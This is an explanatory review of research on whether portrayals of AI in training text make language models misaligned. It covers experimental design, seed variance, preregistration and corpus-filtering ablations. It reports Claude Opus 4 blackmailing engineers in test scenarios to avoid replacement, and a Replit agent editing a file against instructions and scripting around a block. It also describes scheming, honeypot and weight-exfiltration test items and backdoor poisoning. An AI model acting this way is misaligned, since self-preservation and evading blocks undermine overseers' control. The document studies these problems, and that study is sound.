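# Decisive Experiments on Whether AI Portrayals in Training Data Shape Model Alignment

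## What is in dispute, and how a model is trained

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learns by predicting text, most of it from the public web. The web contains a great deal about AI, including novels and films in which a computer turns on its crew, news stories about chatbots that went wrong, and research papers on how an AI might deceive the people who run it. A portrayal is any text, fictional or factual, that depicts how AI systems behave.

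Since early 2025, AI researchers have debated whether portrayals of AI in training data affect how models trained on them behave. A model is misaligned when it acts against the intentions of its developers and users, for example by lying to them or resisting shutdown. Self-fulfilling misalignment occurs when a model behaves badly because its training text describes AIs as behaving badly. If this happens on a large scale, developers should choose carefully which writing about AI to include in training data, and safety researchers' own papers are part of the problem. The answer depends heavily on what later training does to the effects of the early text, so this section first describes the order of training.

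### From raw text to an assistant

Training begins with a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, are random. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers run a huge text corpus through the network and adjust the parameters so that it gets better at predicting each next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If the text is the opening of a news report, the model writes more of the report. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions in the same style. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes a base model as generally not yet suited to specific practical uses.

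Most portrayals of AI enter at this stage, scattered among the rest of the data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes them as ranging from fictional AI systems to technical papers on scheming models and on reward hacking, which means earning a reward by a trick instead of doing the task.

Many developers then run a short stage of midtraining on selected or synthetic documents (machine-written articles, stories or reports) that still look like pretraining text. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) names two purposes of midtraining, widening the range of subjects a model handles and lengthening the passages it can take in at once. Experimenters can also use midtraining to train a model on a few billion tokens of stories about AI without paying for pretraining again.

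Everything after that is post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. The mixture that Tice and colleagues reused from the Olmo 3 project, for example, has 2.15 million conversations on safety, science, general chat and following instructions. Next is preference training, in which a person, or a smaller model that predicts human preferences, scores possible answers, and the model is trained toward the answers that score higher. Last is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a reward for success, such as a program passing its tests, strengthens the behavior that led to it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on that family of open models, describes the same order, with an extra stage for long documents after midtraining. According to *What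 Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL for language models, developers who train models for reasoning and for agent work (tasks of many steps with tools) often skip preference training.

Little of the text used in post-training discusses AI systems the way a novel or news story might, but all of it is about AI in the sense that each example conversation shows how an assistant behaves.

The stages differ greatly in size. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion of midtraining and 45 billion of post-training. Pretraining therefore supplies about 97% of the text, midtraining about 2% and post-training less than 1%. Midtraining varies most between developers. For another open model, the same paper counts 3.2 trillion tokens of midtraining and 8 trillion of pretraining.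 Token counts are a poor guide to how much each stage matters for a model's conduct, because a few billion tokens aimed at the assistant's behaviour could easily outweigh trillions that mostly concern other things.

Text about AI seen early in training could still affect the finished model in two ways. The first is out-of-context learning, in which a model absorbs a statement during training and acts on it elsewhere. For example, a model trained on articles about a chatbot that answers only in German may itself answer in German when a prompt gives it that chatbot's name. The second involves personas, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Working out who is speaking makes the next words easier to predict, so a network trained to predict well should learn to simulate the speakers in its corpus. *Story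 Imprinting* (2026) summarises a theory of this kind, the Persona Selection Model of Marks and colleagues, in which pretraining teaches the model to simulate many humans, fictional characters and AIs, and post-training selects one persona, the Assistant, and refines it.

On that theory, the base model already contains personas it could adopt as an AI assistant, some of them unpleasant. Tice and colleagues use "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model tends to show when prompted to act as a particular persona, here an AI assistant. The prior matters for RL in particular because RL reshapes attempts that the model already makes, as *What Broke & Why* puts it, and cannot reinforce an attempt that never occurs. If a base model sometimes cheats or threatens when playing an AI, careless rewards can strengthen that behaviour.

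### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about self-fulfilling misalignment tend to slide between three claims:

(a) Portrayals can change a model's behaviour under some conditions.

(b) The portrayals already on the internet cause a material share of the misbehaviour of finished models.

(c) Adding good portrayals to training is a useful remedy.

The main dispute is over (b), which is also the hardest of the three to state exactly, because "share" implies a comparison with a model that does not exist, one given the same training but without any portrayals. Suppose the finished model misbehaves in 10 of 100 test cases and the model without portrayals would misbehave in 8. Portrayals would then account for a fifth of the misbehaviour. People could agree on that figure and still disagree about whether a fifth is "material".

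Each of these claims could be true without the others. Portrayals might change behaviour only when they are concentrated in the training data, or only when no further training follows. In either case (a) would be true, but we would learn almost nothing from it about ordinary models. Good portrayals might improve behaviour even if bad portrayals didn't cause the problem. And the portrayals already on the web could be doing real damage that no number of good ones would undo.

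Most experiments bear on (a) or (c) because training an existing model on additional documents takes little compute. Testing (b) means pretraining a model again without the portrayals. Tice and colleagues did this with fairly small models of 6.9 billion parameters, and each run still took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end AI chip.

### What the parties hold

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the hypothesis its current form in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), posted under the name TurnTrout. Turner argued that training a powerful model to predict essays about how powerful models will have bad goals may make it more likely to adopt bad goals. The same text might also teach it how to get around security and monitoring. Turner considered this unproven and asked for tests in stages, each to go ahead only if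 the one before gave a positive signal. Researchers would first build a dataset and use it to measure existing models, then compare remedies at small scale, and finally an industry lab would try the remedies at large scale. Turner also asked people to intervene on AI training and leave human discussion alone. Later, in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner still called the idea "pretty hypothetical" but thought the mechanism was likely real.

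The fullest case against worrying about AI portrayals is the AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, which Scott Alexander wrote in July 2025. The group had published a scenario in which an AI turns on its makers, and critics had said that such stories might bring about the outcome they warned of. The group replied that pretraining is "a minority influence" on a model's alignment. It argued that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant its developers trained, not like the Terminator, and even seems to share its parent company's interest in altruism and animal rights, which few web authors or fictional robots have. When Claude does misbehave, for example by flattering users, the group more often blames what post-training rewarded.

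That is good evidence about a model's usual behavior, but weaker evidence about its rare behavior in unusual situations, which is what most of the concern is about.

The group also expects the balance to keep shifting toward post-training. It cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch that RL for reasoning would grow from 1–10% of training compute in mid-2025 to half by 2026. It knows of no formal argument that a stage's share of compute equals its share of a model's values, but it finds a link intuitive. It fears that this shift will bring a different source of misalignment, because long practice at hard tasks may teach a model to pursue success above everything else. Its example is a coding agent at the company Replit that edited a file against instructions. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate script to get around the block and then tried to persuade users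 to make the edit.

The AI Futures Project accepts claim (a), but only when conditions are "exactly right", which it takes to mean that the portrayals are very prominent in training and that little later training pushes the other way. It interprets the experiments available at the time as showing that post-training aimed at behaviour removes most of the effect. Its best-known remark is that anything it writes is "a drop in the ocean". One more story may well make no difference even if all the stories together make a large one, so the remark defends the group's own publishing but does not bear on claim (b). If later experiments show a serious problem, the group would want companies to clean their training data. It adds that such a result would be good news in a way, since developers could then give a model a million stories of AIs behaving well.

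Anthropic, which makes Claude, took the opposite view in May 2026. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had found that the model sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being replaced. *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026) quotes the company's statement that it believes the original source of this behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

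The reasoning behind this has two steps, and the second is less well supported. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes two main hypotheses: that post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or that the behaviour came from the pretrained model and post-training had not discouraged it enough. Anthropic now thinks the second is largely responsible, based on experiments with its own later training. The longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), describes Claude as taking the test prompt for the start of a dramatic story and falling back on what pretraining led it to expect of an AI there. There is less evidence for the further step, from "pretraining" to "evil AI on the internet". Kutasov and colleagues write only that the model "most likely" got these expectations from science fiction. Thrillers are full of people who blackmail someone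 to save themselves, and if pretraining teaches a model to simulate humans as well as AIs, a base model could have learned blackmail from them.

Anthropic and the AI Futures Project offer explanations that can both be right. Anthropic's is that the model reverts to its prior in situations its safety training doesn't cover. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training was chat without tool use, and the blackmail appeared when the model was acting through tools. The AI Futures Project's is that post-training overrides the prior for the behaviour it addresses. The remaining dispute is over how many of the situations a deployed model meets fall outside its post-training, and whether portrayals of AI determine how it behaves in them.

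### Why watching finished models cannot decide it

In the Transformer article, Turner observes that the misbehaviour of current models is suspiciously close to what people had earlier predicted online. The predictions may have been correct, researchers may look only for the behaviours they already expect, or the predictions may have helped cause the misbehaviour. A model that resists shutdown looks the same in all three cases. The AI Futures Project's account of RL also predicts much the same behaviour, since an agent intent on finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off.

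Every leading model learned from roughly the same web, including its portrayals of villainous AI, so nobody can compare one with an otherwise identical model that never saw them. Comparing models from different companies does not isolate the effect of these portrayals, because the models also differ in size, data and post-training. Older models saw less writing about AI, but they were also smaller and trained differently. Claude models since Haiku 4.5 no longer blackmail anyone in Anthropic's test, but this does not settle the question either. Anthropic had changed several parts of its training by then, and better safety training should reduce blackmail whatever first caused it.

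Occasionally a behaviour shows signs of where it came from. Anthropic reported that Claude 4, during training, sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from one of the company's own research papers, probably because public transcripts from that research had ended up in the training data. Such cases support claim (a), but they don't show how much ordinary misbehaviour comes from the many portrayals that leave no such signs.

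Researchers therefore have to build the comparison model, which leads to four designs. They can train two otherwise identical models, removing the portrayals from the pretraining corpus of only one. They can add portrayals in the amounts and forms found on the web. They can put every version through the full post-training that a commercial model receives, including RL, before measuring anything. And they can repeat the comparison at several model sizes to see whether the difference grows or shrinks with size.

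## What to measure, and what to fix before the first run

Each of these four designs compares how often two models misbehave when they differ in one known way, so all four can share one notation. Let Y(d, p, s) be the misalignment rate, the share of test cases in which a model takes the misaligned action. The dose d is the kind and amount of AI portrayals in the training text, p is the model's post-training, and s is its size. "Natural" means whatever portrayals an ordinary web corpus contains, "removed" means the same corpus without them, and other doses add a stated number of tokens of good or bad portrayals.

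The natural effect of portrayals is

Y(natural, p, s) − Y(removed, p, s)

and its share of the misbehaviour is that difference divided by Y(natural, p, s). In the earlier example of 10 misaligned cases in 100 against 8, the natural effect is 2 percentage points.

Written this way, the three claims turn out to be three different contrasts:

- Claim (a) holds if Y(d, p, s) differs from Y(removed, p, s) for at least one combination of dose, post-training and size, however artificial.
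- Claim (b) holds if the natural effect is a material share of Y(natural, p, s) when p is the full post-training of a commercial model and s is a commercial model's size.
- Claim (c) holds if Y(natural, p, s) minus Y(natural plus good portrayals, p, s) is large enough to justify the cost of adding them.

An experimenter who adds stories about villainous AIs to an ordinary corpus and sees misbehaviour rise has measured the effect of extra stories. We can draw conclusions about (b) from that result only if we know how behaviour changes with dose. The stories already on the web may have done all the damage such stories can do, in which case adding more would change nothing even though the natural effect was large.

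The natural effect is also a net effect, because removing all writing about AI removes both positive and negative portrayals. If the positive ones matter more, the natural effect will be negative. Measuring the effect of negative portrayals alone requires a separate arm that removes only those from the training data.

Both sides should agree before the first run whether to measure the effect in percentage points or as a relative difference, because the two scales can support opposite conclusions. Suppose a base model misbehaves in 40% of cases with portrayals and 30% without, and post-training lowers these rates to 8% and 6%. The natural effect has fallen from 10 percentage points to 2, so a sceptic can fairly call it nearly gone. But the rate without portrayals is 25% lower than the rate with them both before and after post-training, so the other side can fairly say that the effect persisted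 in full.

### Tests at increasing distance from the text

The measured outcome also depends on the test. A model may learn from its training data what people expect AIs to do and repeat it when asked, without acting that way. A useful set of tests therefore starts with ones that closely resemble the training text and moves to ones that resemble it less.

Multiple-choice questions are the measure closest to the training data. Tice and colleagues used 4,174 of them, each a short scenario with one aligned and one misaligned action. For 2,671 questions, they generated thousands of synthetic documents in which AIs faced similar situations. They wrote none for the other 1,503, to test whether any effect extended beyond the scenarios in the documents. A base model can take this test because it only has to predict which option comes next. But Tice and colleagues describe the result as measuring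 how the model predicts an "AI assistant" persona will behave, and a model can predict bad conduct without engaging in it.

Free conversation is a step further away. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) studied whether midtraining documents can teach a model to confine bad behaviour to one specially marked context. The researchers took the same 4,174 questions, removed the two options, and had another language model grade the answers. Among other tests, they also asked "What are your goals?" 300 times and sent 313 forbidden requests. All of these tests are single exchanges, and O'Brien and colleagues say they cannot rule out different results in long agentic tasks.

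In one of their tests, which came closer to measuring action, the model played a customer-service agent and received an encoded offer to smuggle out its weights (the file of its parameters) if it ran a malicious database command. Hardly any model accepted, and none did so more than once in 100 attempts. A test with rates this low cannot distinguish two experimental arms, since even zero cases in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. Researchers should first try each test on an existing model and drop any on which the model almost never or almost always misbehaves.

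The furthest step is an agentic evaluation, which tests the model acting as an agent, as in the scenario where Claude sometimes blackmailed an engineer. At least one such task should look nothing like a story about AI, such as a long programming job in which the model could quietly weaken the tests it has to pass. Base models are poor at these tasks, so agentic results exist only for post-trained models, and the smallest models may be too weak even after post-training.

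### The training run is the unit

Tice and colleagues trained each of their four main arms only once, at about 20,000 GPU-hours (hours on one AI chip) a run. Their error bars come from eight prompt formats (four slight rewordings, each with the answer options in both orders). These bars measure how much one model's score depends on wording and option order. But the claim is about a corpus's effect on models in general, so we also need to know how much the score would change if the team retrained the same arm from a different seed.

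Training one model per condition and scoring it on several measures gives precise scores for those two models, but almost no information about which condition produces more misalignment. Adding questions would not help either, because with 2,671 questions and a misalignment rate near 45%, the sampling error on one model's score is already only about 1 point. The spread between runs is still unknown.

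*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, treats reruns of the same recipe as the control because they show what differences appear when nothing has changed. In that study, the variation between training runs was roughly twice the error bar that researchers usually quote.

The best public evidence on pretraining seeds concerns capabilities. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on standard tests was mostly steady across seeds, but two of the ten models at the largest size were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. Agreement on individual answers was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance), so two models with the same average accuracy can give different answers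 to individual questions.

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) pretrained ten models that differed only in their random initial weights. At 7 billion parameters, they are the closest match in size to Tice's models. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.2 points on a benchmark of about 10,000 questions to 2.2 points on one of 100. All ten models saw the data in the same order, so these figures probably understate the spread between runs that differ in both initial weights and data order.

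Madaan and colleagues also found that scores vary much less between runs, relative to their mean, when researchers record the probability a model gives to an answer rather than just the answer it picks. This method is worth using in multiple-choice tests of misalignment, but the lower variation overstates its benefit, because these probabilities also move over a narrower range when the model really changes.

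Misalignment may well vary more between training runs than capability does. Gender-bias scores in *PolyPythias* differed widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable benchmarks, and new misalignment tests could easily have the same fault. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measures how often safety-trained models fail to refuse, and attributes 49% of the variance to the pretraining data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed.

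The spread between seeds also depends on the dose. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained models of 11.5 million parameters on simple stories after changing "an" to "a" before vowels in varying fractions of cases. With no edits, three seeds scored between 95% and 98% on the grammar rule, and with every case edited, all three scored zero. With three quarters edited, they scored 28%, 13% and 47%. If the natural dose of AI portrayals is similarly intermediate, the result of a single run per arm could depend heavily on the seed.

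Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger models converge again across seeds late in training, while those of small models never do. Measuring the spread across seeds on small models may therefore overestimate it for large ones.

### Seeds after pretraining

Post-training also adds variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five fine-tuning runs, differing only in seed, for each pairing of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.73 for harmfulness with one seed and 0.82 with another.

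Variation between seeds can be much worse in reinforcement learning. O'Brien and colleagues trained models for 2,000 steps with rewards for giving dangerous advice. Runs of the same model began to turn misaligned several hundred steps apart, and some never did. The average over seeds rises smoothly, but no single run follows that curve, because it combines runs at different points of the same transition. A model that looks safe at step 2,000 might have become misaligned with more training.

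O'Brien and colleagues also retrained their main model on a new midtraining corpus of the same size, generated by the same procedure. After ordinary fine-tuning on harmful advice, the retrained model gave such advice in 26% of cases, compared with 21% for the original. After RL, the retrained model was much worse at confining the behaviour. They conclude that whether a midtraining run has a lasting effect depends partly on chance. Researchers who add synthetic documents should therefore treat the sample of documents, as well as the seed, as a source of variation.

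### How many runs it takes

The usual formula for comparing two arms gives the number of runs needed in each:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same arm, and δ is the effect the experimenters want to detect. The 1.96 is the cutoff for a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ if it exists.

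If σ is 4 points, a value chosen for illustration, detecting a 5-point effect takes 2 × 7.84 × 16 / 25, or about 10 runs per arm. Two arms come to 20 runs, or about 400,000 GPU-hours at the compute per run that Tice and colleagues report. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $800,000, which is a lot for a university group but very little for a frontier lab. Doubling σ to 8 points raises the requirement to about 40 runs per arm, and halving it to 2 lowers it to about 3, so a small pilot just to estimate σ would probably be worth the money.

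Three runs per arm give an almost 90% chance of detecting a true 14-point effect, the size of gap that Tice and colleagues report for their filter on base models. The formula gives 1.3, which rounds up to 2, but it treats σ as known. With 2 runs per arm, the experimenters must estimate σ from the same data, which raises the cutoff from 1.96 to 4.30 and lowers the chance of detection to about a half.

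Starting several post-training runs from each pretrained model can save some money, because post-training costs far less than pretraining again. Suppose pretraining seeds contribute a standard deviation of 3.2 points and post-training seeds 2.4, for a combined standard deviation of 4. Averaging four post-training runs per base model then cuts the number of pretraining runs needed to detect a 5-point effect from about 10 per arm to about 7. Further post-training runs help much less, because they don't reduce the variation between pretraining runs.

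This arithmetic does not hold if runs split into two groups, as the RL runs did. If one run in five becomes thoroughly misaligned and the others show no misalignment, the standard deviation between runs is 40 points, and detecting a 5-point effect takes about 1,000 runs per arm by the formula. Experimenters who expect that pattern should report how many runs became misaligned and when, and should not try to detect small shifts in the average.

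### What a null result has to show

Suppose the experimenters train three runs per arm, σ is again 4, and the arms differ by 1 point. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +10 points. The difference is far from statistically significant, but this doesn't show that portrayals have no effect. The data are about as consistent with removing portrayals preventing 10 points of misbehaviour as with removing them adding 8.

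Experimenters need an equivalence test to support a claim of no material effect. They first set a margin, the largest effect they would ignore. They then run two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that the effect is at least that large in the harmful direction and one against the same hypothesis for the opposite direction. They can claim equivalence only if both tests reject, which in practice means that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The three-run experiment fails with a margin of 5 points because its 90% interval reaches 8.

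Showing that an effect is small can take more runs than finding a large one. If the true effect is zero and σ is 4, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 5 points takes about 11 runs per arm. Establishing it within 2 points takes about 69 runs per arm, or 2.8 million GPU-hours for two arms. The AI Futures Project's side of the dispute has a slightly easier task because it only has to show that portrayals do not cause much harm, and can leave open whether they help. That requires only one of the two one-sided tests used to show equivalence, so a 5-point margin takes about 8 runs per arm.

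The margin also has to suit the base rate. If the base rate is 45%, a 5-point difference is a ninth of the misbehaviour, which many people would be willing to ignore. If post-training has already brought the rate down to 10%, a 5-point margin would let two models count as equivalent when one misbehaves half as often as the other.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which studies when separately trained models come to represent things alike, uses a stricter version. Its protocol is to train separate pairs of runs, count the pairs that differ by no more than a tolerance fixed in advance, and put a one-sided 95% bound on the proportion. This measures how often individual runs agree, which a comparison of averages does not. To conclude that at least 90% of pairs agree, 29 pairs in a row would have to pass, which would take over a million GPU-hours at 20,000 per run.

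### What to write down in advance

Preregistration means publishing the design, the measures, the analysis and the predictions before any results exist. Here it has to settle:

- which arms to train, including a control that loses the same number of tokens chosen at random, because removing and replacing text may change a model whatever the text was about;
- the exact filter and its error rate on a hand-labelled sample, because "removed" only ever means what the filter catches;
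- the doses, in tokens and as a share of the corpus;
- the number of seeds at each stage, and the rule for discarding a failed run;
- one primary outcome, with the other tests as secondary;
- the smallest effect that matters, in points and as a share;
- the analysis, with the training run as the unit;
- when to stop;
- each side's numerical prediction.

The rule for discarding runs matters because even reasonable exclusions can be disputed. O'Brien and colleagues left two seeds of one comparison arm out of their figures, one because the model's ability to follow instructions had collapsed and the other because they had only half evaluated it, and later ran a replacement. Both exclusions look reasonable, and the team disclosed them, but in a contested experiment the losing side will ask whether the winners would have dropped a collapsed run that helped them.

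The stopping rule matters because runs are expensive and will probably finish a few at a time. If experimenters test for significance five times as results come in, using the usual 5% level each time, their risk of a false positive rises to about 14%. To avoid this, they can either commit to a fixed number of runs or plan the checks beforehand, with a stricter cutoff at each.

Machine-learning researchers rarely preregister experiments, but some do. Marin, a project that develops language models in public, requires each experiment to begin with a written prediction, which under its rules "serves as a preregistration". Contributors also run a tiny test version and estimate the cost of the full run, and others review both before the full run begins. The rules require metrics and a hypothesis, which may be as loose as "optimizer A will be faster", but not a number of seeds or a stopping rule.

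Marin's *About Delphi* describes another, much more precise prediction. The team used small models to forecast the final training loss of a 25-billion-parameter model, registered the forecast, and came within 0.2%. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run itself. This shows that a team can preregister a large pretraining run, but it is little evidence about whether anyone can forecast misbehaviour, because training loss is about the most predictable number in the field.

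Li and Sreedhar's experiment is closer to what is needed. They varied the dose of their edit to the training text, trained three seeds at each dose, and reserved other seeds for a blind replication. They committed their thresholds and predictions to version control before looking at the relevant data. They also decided in advance that a prediction would not count if the edit damaged unrelated abilities. At one dose it did, so they discarded a result that would have counted in their favour. They also report failed predictions, including one that failed because of a single outlying run. But their models are about 600 times smaller than Tice's, and the behaviour they tested is grammar.

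*TypedCSIP* (2026), a study of pretraining for classifying conflicts between Chinese laws, sets the better example for the number of runs. Its preregistration on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, fixed 18 seeds, treated the seed as the unit of analysis, and ruled out adding runs afterwards. A random number generator chose the seeds, so nobody could pick favourable ones.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that cheap experiments need preregistration most, in reply to Horton and colleagues, who saw little benefit in it when an experiment costs a dollar. This complements an old argument that expensive experiments need it less, because the cost already discourages researchers from trying one design after another. Both arguments apply to a pretraining study. Each run takes 20,000 GPU-hours, but once the models exist, testing them with different questions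 or grading the answers another way costs almost nothing, so a team disappointed with its first result can try dozens of variations.

The same paper answers the complaint that preregistration forces researchers to test null hypotheses. They can just as easily register the quantity they want to estimate and the threshold for a decision. This suits the natural effect, because the dispute is over its size.

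*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) reports that results obtained by p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result, often fail to carry over to a different model. It therefore proposes that researchers commit to their prompts, their rules for reading the answers and their outcome formula before the model that will confirm the result exists. A new team could use the models released by Tice and colleagues to find questions that work, then freeze those questions before training new seeds.

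So far the parties have mostly stated their predictions in words rather than numbers. "Minority influence", the AI Futures Project's phrase for the effect of pretraining as a whole, could mean 5% or 45%. A useful prediction gives a figure for the natural effect at each combination of test, post-training and size. Anthropic's account implies a small effect in ordinary chat, which its safety training covered, and a larger one in agentic situations, which it did not cover. Someone who thinks post-training dominates everywhere would predict an effect near zero in both. The first runs should test the combinations where the predictions differ most.

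## Removing portrayals of AI from the pretraining text

To estimate the natural effect, researchers have to filter the web's portrayals of AI out of the corpus and pretrain a new model. Making an existing model "unlearn" them is not a good substitute. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Data Filtering* that one leading unlearning method mostly hid what the model knew. A 254-million-parameter model that had unlearned biology this way regained its original performance on biology text after training on about 13 million more tokens of it, while models trained from the start without biology articles needed 85 to 92 million to reach the same level.

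### How the ablation works

An ablation is an arm from which the experimenters have removed one ingredient. Here it takes five steps.

1. Classify the documents. A pretraining corpus holds hundreds of millions of them, so a program has to do this, either by matching keywords or with a small trained classifier.
2. Remove every document that the program marks as portraying AI.
3. Replace the removed documents with the same amount of other text. Otherwise the filtered model would also have less training, and any difference might come from that.
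4. Train two models with the same architecture, settings and number of steps, one on each corpus. Ideally each replacement goes exactly where the removed document stood, so that the runs otherwise see the same text in the same order.
5. Give both models the same tests and subtract one misalignment rate from the other.

Tice and colleagues have run the only full experiment of this kind. They trained their models on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, a cleaned collection of web pages, and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. The midtraining text was mostly long or high-quality documents, plus a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to teach the models the format of the later test.

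The first step used a blocklist of 685 terms. It removed any document containing one of 221 terms, which included the names of fictional AIs (HAL 9000, Skynet), AI companies and safety organisations, and general vocabulary such as "large language models". The other 464 terms worked in pairs. The blocklist removed a document if it contained both one of 128 words for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and one of 336 mostly negative words, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "extinction", anywhere in the text.

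The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. Tice and colleagues replaced the flagged text with documents drawn at random from the rest. In pretraining, the filtered model was trained on 453.5 billion tokens of distinct text and 46.5 billion tokens of repeats.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 test questions from writing about AI safety. It based the first set, which has matching synthetic documents, on blog posts by Anthropic and Redwood Research, essays by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, two podcasts, and the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027. The second set came from a textbook. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Every prompt begins by telling the model that it is an AI.

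The unfiltered base model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time on the first set, and the filtered model 31%. On the textbook set the rates were 40% and 22%. Removing the text cut misaligned choices by about a third on the first set and almost half on the textbook set. This is the only direct measurement so far of something close to the natural effect, and the effect is large. Adding about 5 billion tokens of synthetic documents about misbehaving AIs to the ordinary corpus had a smaller effect, raising the rate by 6 points on the first set and not at all on the textbook set.

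### What else the filter changed

The blocklist removed much more than portrayals of AI. The filtered model lost good, bad and neutral writing about AI, along with some text about other things. Many of the most frequent triggers were technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks". "Transformer" was on the list, so the filter probably removed some guides to electrical equipment too. "Goals" counted as a negative word, so a positive report on a robot football match would also have been removed. One of the removed documents that Tice and colleagues print is a podcast transcript, mostly an advertisement for a free course on professional networking, in which a guest mentions "genocidal conflict" with another intelligent species.

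Tice and colleagues think the filtered model probably knows less about the situations in the test, because it read almost nothing about AIs facing high-stakes choices. They also gave the base models a personality test of about 8,000 questions, and the filtered model scored worse than the unfiltered one on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They think it had a poor idea of how an "AI system" should behave, so its answers moved closer to chance.

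Guessing can't explain the main result, because a model that guesses between two options scores 50%, and filtering moved the score away from 50%. But ignorance could still affect the answers. Some questions describe a honeypot, a fake opportunity to misbehave that researchers set up as a test. One option is to behave as usual, and the other is to behave well now, because this is probably a test, and misbehave later. A model that knows nothing about honeypots may pick the first because it sounds like what a decent person would do. A model that has read about them also knows what a scheming AI does next. It gives worse answers, but possibly because it knows the scenario and not because it has a more villainous idea of what AIs are like.

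Anyone with the released models could easily test part of this by rewriting the questions to be about a human employee. If the filtered model also answers these questions better, the filter changed something more general than the model's view of AI. A difference in general ability is a less likely explanation, because the two models averaged 0.49 and 0.48 on seven standard benchmarks after post-training.

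The two models also differed in ways unrelated to the subject of the text. The unfiltered model began as a pretrained checkpoint from an earlier project with nearly the same settings, so the team did not train the two side by side. It also had the strongest tendency of all the base models to favour an option because of its position, which pulls a score towards 50% because the testers ask every question in both orders. For example, if a model that would otherwise score 31% picked the first option regardless of content on a fifth of the questions, its score would rise to about 35%. Under most prompts the base models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time, which corresponds to a bias on at most about a fifth of questions, so position probably explains no more than 4 points of the 14-point gap.

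Chance could explain more, because each arm had only one run. If the standard deviation between runs is 4 points, the illustrative value used earlier, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, and a 14-point gap is about 2.4 times that. If the standard deviation between runs is 8 points, the gap is only 1.2 times the standard deviation of the difference, and chance alone would often produce a gap that large.

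The test was multiple choice. Tice and colleagues chose to use their compute on several models too weak for agentic tasks instead of fewer, more capable ones, and they describe their results as measuring "propensities rather than execution".

### Filter leakage

A filter will miss some of the documents it is meant to catch. Two measures of its performance are recall, the share of the target text that it catches, and precision, the share of what it catches that belongs to the target.

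Suppose a corpus of 500 billion tokens contains 1 billion tokens of negative AI portrayals, and a filter removes them with 95% recall. The 50 million tokens it misses are 0.01% of the corpus, but at 1,000 tokens per document they still amount to 50,000 documents.

How much this matters depends on how the effect grows with the amount of text. If the effect is proportional to the amount of text, a true natural effect of 15 points will show up as a little over 14, and the error is small enough to ignore. But if the effect levels off, and 50 million tokens are enough to produce half of the maximum effect, the filtered model will keep more than half of the natural effect, and the experiment will show about 7 points instead of 15.

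Leakage therefore biases the measured effect towards zero, so a null result from a leaky filter is weak evidence that portrayals don't matter. If anything, leakage made the gap that Tice and colleagues found smaller than the true effect.

Some evidence suggests that even a small amount of text left after filtering can affect a model. Shilov and colleagues trained 64-million-parameter models on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to produce a model that knew no Spanish by filtering out the Spanish stories. When even a few got through, the models' Spanish improved quickly. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 planted documents were enough to teach a model a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger. This held for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20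 times as much clean text as the smallest.

If portrayals work like planted backdoors, the number of leaked documents matters more than their share of the corpus. A filter with fixed recall then protects larger models less, because more documents leak from their larger corpora. Shilov and colleagues draw this conclusion for dangerous knowledge. The analogy is imperfect because nothing else in a corpus contradicts a planted backdoor, whereas in an ordinary corpus each story about a villainous AI competes with everything else written about AI. But a filtered corpus has little other writing about AI left, so leaked stories would face less competition there.

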